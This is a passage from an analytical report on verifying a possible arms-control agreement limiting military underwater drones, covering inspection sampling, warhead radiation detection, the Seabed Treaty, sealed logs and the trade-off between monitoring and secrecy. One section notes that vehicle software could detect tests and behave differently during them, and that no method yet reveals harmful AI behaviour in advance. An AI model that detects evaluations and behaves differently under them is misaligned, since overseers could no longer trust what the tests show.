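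Most of the checks had stopped years before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, and Washington then withheld most of its own data. The expiry therefore ended the legal limits and any prospect of reviving the inspections, but neither side lost much information.

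There has been little progress since. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main provisions for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but a statement like that does not give inspectors access to anything.

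An agreement on UUVs would therefore have to create its own inspection system instead of extending an existing one. That system would probably have to start small, since Mauricio Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

### Counting vehicles

Inspectors do not need to examine every vehicle. Suppose a navy declares 50 UUVs, of which 5 break the rules, and inspectors choose 10 at random. The first vehicle they choose has a 45 in 50 chance of being legal. If it is, the second has a 44 in 49 chance, and so on. The chance that they catch at least one violation is

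P = 1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) = 69%

A second inspection of 10, chosen afresh from all 50, raises the chance of detection to 90%. This may be enough to deter a government that would lose a valuable agreement if inspectors caught it. But the calculation assumes inspectors recognise every violation they look at. If they recognise only half, a single inspection has a 42% chance of detecting a violation.

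A more serious problem is that the sampling calculation covers only declared vehicles, and a government planning to cheat has no reason to declare illegal ones. If it declared 50 legal UUVs and kept 20 illegal ones in a warehouse, inspectors would find no violation even if they examined all 50 declared vehicles.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. Mauricio Baker describes how an international inspection system designed mainly for declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

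A UUV agreement could let inspectors visit undeclared places too. If 2 of 200 wharves and warehouses contained hidden vehicles and inspectors visited 10 at random each year, they would have about a 10% chance of visiting at least one of those two sites. The chance would be lower if the owner could move the vehicles before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors could do better by watching the exits of a few factories, as they did under the INF Treaty, if they knew about every factory.

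Serial numbers on hard-to-copy tags would also help. If every legal vehicle carried one, finding a single untagged vehicle could reveal a violation, although inspectors would still have to prove who owned it. If each of 20 hidden vehicles had a 2% chance per year of breaking down and being caught in a fishing net, the chance of at least one being found this way would be 33% in the first year and 87% over five years. A state could avoid this risk by keeping its hidden vehicles in storage until a war.

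Civilian vehicles complicate the count because survey companies and scientists use UUVs too. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe how governments want to limit a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. If an agreement exempted survey craft, a navy could store spare vehicles at a survey company, but counting those craft would restrict ordinary ocean research.

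### Measuring size and range

Between the world wars, naval powers limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships without inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that battleships took years to build and were usually built in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Small excesses in tonnage could go unnoticed, but the British navy thought a "large excess would be readily detected".

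Satellites have already photographed China's 40-metre craft, so a limit of 15 metres on UUVs would be fairly easy to check. It would allow the Ghost Shark and Excalibur but ban the largest Chinese vehicles, so it is hard to imagine China agreeing. Modular designs would also make the limit easier to evade. Orca's 26 metres include a payload section about 10 metres long, and an owner could store a short hull and its payload section separately, then join them in a war. A counting rule could address this by assigning every hull the length of the longest version its owner had tested.

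Range is harder to check because it falls sharply as a vehicle speeds up, so an agreement would need to specify a test speed. Radar can follow a missile test but not a UUV's endurance trial, which takes place underwater. Inspectors could calculate the range from the size of the battery compartment, but the owner could later put more batteries in the payload bay.

### Detecting a warhead at sea

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. Thomas (1989), in *Verification of Limits on Long-range Nuclear SLCMs*, identified three difficulties: counting deployed missiles, telling nuclear ones from conventional ones, and the possibility of secret production or stockpiles. All three would apply to UUVs.

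On 5 July 1989, Soviet and American scientists tested whether radiation detectors could find a nuclear warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Soviet navy had removed all but one of the ship's missiles. An American team placed a germanium detector about 70 cm from the centre of the remaining missile's warhead. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which germanium detectors can measure precisely.

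*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that a detector recorded 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 above a neighbouring empty launch tube and 11 on the deck. The gamma rays' energies showed that the warhead contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. But the team calculated that the detector could have identified these materials from no more than about 4 metres above the warhead.

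A Soviet helicopter detected the warhead from much further away, at about 70 metres according to *The Black Sea Experiment*, a first-hand history by Cochran (2011). Its equipment, which Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009) describe in a work of the same title, measured neutrons. Two other Soviet detectors failed to find the warhead. Cochran later heard at a Soviet institute that such helicopters had spied on American ships and could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one.

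None of these radiation detectors would work on a submerged UUV. Fetter and colleagues calculated that weakening the most penetrating gamma rays a hundredfold would have hidden them from a detector outside the launch tube. Just over a metre of seawater weakens them that much, and water stops neutrons over even shorter distances. Inspectors would have to lift the vehicle out of the water or examine it in a dry dock.

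Shielding could defeat them there too. A tungsten layer that fitted into the 12 cm gap above the Slava's missile would have been enough. Inspectors could look for shielding, or test for it by passing gamma rays through the hull. They could also use an active detector, which fires neutrons at an object and measures the neutrons that any uranium or plutonium inside emits in response. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) calls this more reliable and describes a case in which customs equipment failed to detect uranium in a shipping container.

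Poseidon's warhead would be especially hard to detect. After the experiment, scientists from both countries agreed that passive detectors might be unable to find a warhead stored near a nuclear reactor. Poseidon has both in the same hull, and its reactor fuel could also trigger an active detector. A ban on the whole vehicle would therefore be easier to check than a ban on its warhead.

Supporters of inspections thought the main obstacle was political. The physicist and former astronaut Sally Ride and two colleagues argued that existing technology disproved the "myth" that inspections would be too intrusive for navies to accept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Difficulty of Warhead Detection Is Disputed*. Governments were not persuaded, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for annual declarations of how many long-range nuclear cruise missiles each planned to deploy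 at sea, with a limit of 880 and no inspections.

Later that year George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev separately promised to remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships, among other steps. Cochran notes that both sides kept their promises over about two years without a treaty or joint verification. Less than two years before the promises, Colin Powell, America's top military officer, had rejected a similar idea partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Governments could similarly promise not to put nuclear weapons on ordinary UUVs, and the promise might hold if they had no strong wish to put them there. Russia is unlikely to make that promise about Poseidon.

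### Checking where a vehicle has been

If an agreement closed certain waters to UUVs, a coastal state could check compliance by looking for intruders, or an owner could provide records showing where its vehicles had been. The Seabed Treaty has rules for the first method.

Article III of the *Seabed Treaty* (1971) gives each member the right to observe other members' activities on the seabed beyond the 12-mile coastal zone, as long as it does not interfere with them. If an object looks suspicious, the observer must first consult the state responsible. If doubts remain, it must notify the other members, and the states concerned must cooperate on further checks, which may include an inspection. The observer can eventually take the matter to the UN Security Council.

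The treaty also covers objects with no obvious owner. The observer must notify other members and ask those in the region and elsewhere whether the object is theirs. If this doesn't identify the owner, the observer may inspect the object after inviting states in the region to take part. This procedure would suit an unmarked UUV well because it would give the owner a reason to come forward. An owner that stayed silent would have no say in the inspection and would risk having several countries examine its vehicle together.

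However, a UUV can leave while diplomats are still asking whose it is. The treaty is also a weak test of this kind of monitoring. NTI's *Seabed Treaty* notes that smaller states doubted from the start that they could check for violations. The superpowers could have searched more of the seabed than those states could, but they rejected an international inspection body as unnecessary, premature and costly. They also had little reason to cheat, because submarines could carry their nuclear missiles and move them around.

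### Autonomy that changes after the inspection

An agreement between two navies that no UUV may fire a weapon without an order from a person would be hard to verify. An illegal vehicle might have the same torpedoes and antennas as a legal one and differ only in one software setting. Even if inspectors read every line of its code, the owner could install a different version an hour later. A limit on length would be easier to verify, because the owner could not change a vehicle's length so quickly.

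To make such changes harder, inspectors could calculate a "hash" of the software, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. They could then seal the computer and check the hash again later. But navies often need to update their software, for example after a rival introduces a new decoy, and inspectors would have to approve each new version. An owner could also hide a second computer in the hull to control the torpedoes directly.

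Even if the software never changed, inspectors might not be able to tell what it would do. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while there is no equivalent method for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

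A navy could instead demonstrate human control by sending a UUV towards a practice target and showing that it waits for an operator's permission to fire. If the vehicle waits in all of 100 trials, inspectors can be 95% confident that it would fire without permission less than about 3% of the time in the same conditions. They would learn much less about how it behaves in other conditions. Software can also be written to detect a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

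Sealed action logs could record every sonar contact, order and use of a weapon. The owner would keep each log secret but promptly give its rival a hash of it. After an incident, the rival could demand the log and check it against the hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since the owner sent the hash, but not that the log was accurate. An owner could program a vehicle to record an order that no person had given. The log could also be lost if the UUV sank.

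A physical lock would be harder to fake. The torpedo's firing circuit could stay disconnected until a receiver got a coded signal from shore, and a separate sealed device could record each time the lock opened. Inspectors could examine the wiring, and rewiring a vehicle takes longer than copying a file. But a UUV out of contact could not fire, so a navy that wanted armed vehicles for this situation would refuse the lock.

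The lock would also do little to protect missile submarines. A UUV needs no weapon to follow a submarine and report its position, and no lock on its circuits could stop it from following a submarine but still let it follow a planned route.

Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about hardware checks on the training of large AI models, which uses thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could track these chips and use mechanisms built into them, although the methods need much more research. Such checks would be hard to apply to a UUV, because its computer may need only a few chips and its owner could have trained its software elsewhere.

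### When inspections reveal too much

Most of these problems would be smaller if inspectors could go anywhere and read anything. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to this because that access can also help an enemy. An agreement needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

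Their model gives a minimum for the first requirement. If future gains and losses count as much as present ones, a state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here k is the cost of a secret weapons programme, λ is its chance of succeeding in a given period, and G is the gain from success. The chance that monitoring detects the programme is τ, and S is the value of the agreement, which the state loses if the programme succeeds or is detected. If k is 4, λ is 0.2, G is 100 and S is 25, τ must be at least 0.55 to deter the state from cheating. If any monitoring that detects more than 40% of programmes would expose too many of the state's secrets, no agreement is possible.

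The model assumes that other states learn immediately when a secret programme succeeds, because its owner wants to use the new weapons as leverage in negotiations. The owner of UUVs that can follow missile submarines would probably keep the success secret instead, as the United States did in the 1960s. In that case, only monitoring could reveal the violation, and the minimum in the example would rise from 0.55 to 0.64.

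The INF negotiations show how a change in inspections can make agreement possible. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections themselves because their secrets would be exposed. The two sides reached an agreement after a later version gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing details of the others.

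Iraq shows what can happen without such a solution. Before the 2003 war, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. Saddam feared that the inspectors would help the United States overthrow his government, and the CIA had already placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections for this reason, even though it no longer had the banned weapons. American officials thought Iraq was hiding them.

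New START's collapse is harder to explain this way, because both governments had used its inspections for years without apparent harm. Politics and the war in Ukraine clearly mattered. But when Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russian defence sites. His complaint may have been partly an excuse, but it shows how war can make inspections that once seemed safe look dangerous.

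The trade-off between verification and secrecy is severe underwater because a vehicle's location is often its most valuable secret. A navy could prove that a UUV was outside a closed area by reporting its position, but a rival could then find it, avoid it or sink it. If the UUV was guarding a missile submarine, the rival could also use the report to narrow its search for the submarine. Inspecting software poses a similar problem. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI agreements. Inspectors who studied how a UUV recognises submarines could learn which sounds it listens for and help their own navy build quieter submarines or better decoys.

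Better sensors don't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology that makes an agreement easier to check can also make espionage more effective. For example, listening arrays that pick up UUVs also pick up missile submarines.

### Ways to reveal less

An owner could release a vehicle's position only after a delay. A UUV travelling at 5 km/h could be anywhere within 2.2 million km² after a week, so a week-old report would reveal little about its current position. The owner could send a hash of the position log at the start of the delay, so that the owner couldn't later change the log undetected.

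The rival could compare the logs with its own detections. If it had a 5% chance each day of detecting a UUV that was somewhere its log said it wasn't, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one contradiction over 20 days. Logs from all declared vehicles would also make undeclared ones easier to notice, because a detection that matched no log would suggest an undeclared vehicle unless it had another explanation, such as a third country's vehicle or a false alarm. The rival would have to decide whether exposing a false log was worth revealing its sensor.

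Delayed logs would be least useful just before a war, since a navy could move its vehicles towards a submarine base and attack within days, before the logs were shared. Old positions can also reveal habits. If 20 guard vehicles spent every March in the same part of the South China Sea, a rival would know where to look for missile submarines the next March.

Checking UUVs only in port would avoid most of these dangers. New START's inspectors checked submarines this way, and inspectors could count, measure and scan UUVs on a wharf without learning where they had been. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more acceptable where few other secrets are nearby, so owners could bring UUVs to wharves away from missile submarines. However, inspectors would know only what a vehicle carried when they saw it. Fetter and colleagues thought that the Slava's crew could not remove its missiles at sea without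 another ship's crane, but a mother ship built to launch and recover UUVs might let its crew change their payloads at sea.

A neutral organisation could hold the logs and inspection results and report only whether each side was complying. In theory this removes the trade-off, because neither rival learns the other's secrets. But both would have to trust the organisation to report violations and keep out spies, which is harder to do since the CIA used inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence.

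Closed areas require the least disclosure, because the owner reports nothing. The coastal state monitors them with sensors that it probably wants for its own defence anyway. Any foreign UUV inside the boundary is a violation, whatever it carries and however its software works. In the earlier example, a defender with a 1% daily chance of finding each vehicle had a 22% chance of finding a single intruder within 25 days. With ten intruders, the chance of finding at least one rises to 92%, and with 40, finding at least one is almost certain.

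The coastal state would therefore miss most UUVs sent alone to spy but probably notice a long hunt for a large fleet of missile submarines. China or Russia would be better protected than a country with only one missile submarine at sea. Three UUVs waiting outside that country's port for five days might detect the submarine as it left, and the country would have only a 14% chance of finding any of them first. The chance would be lower if the country had few sensors.
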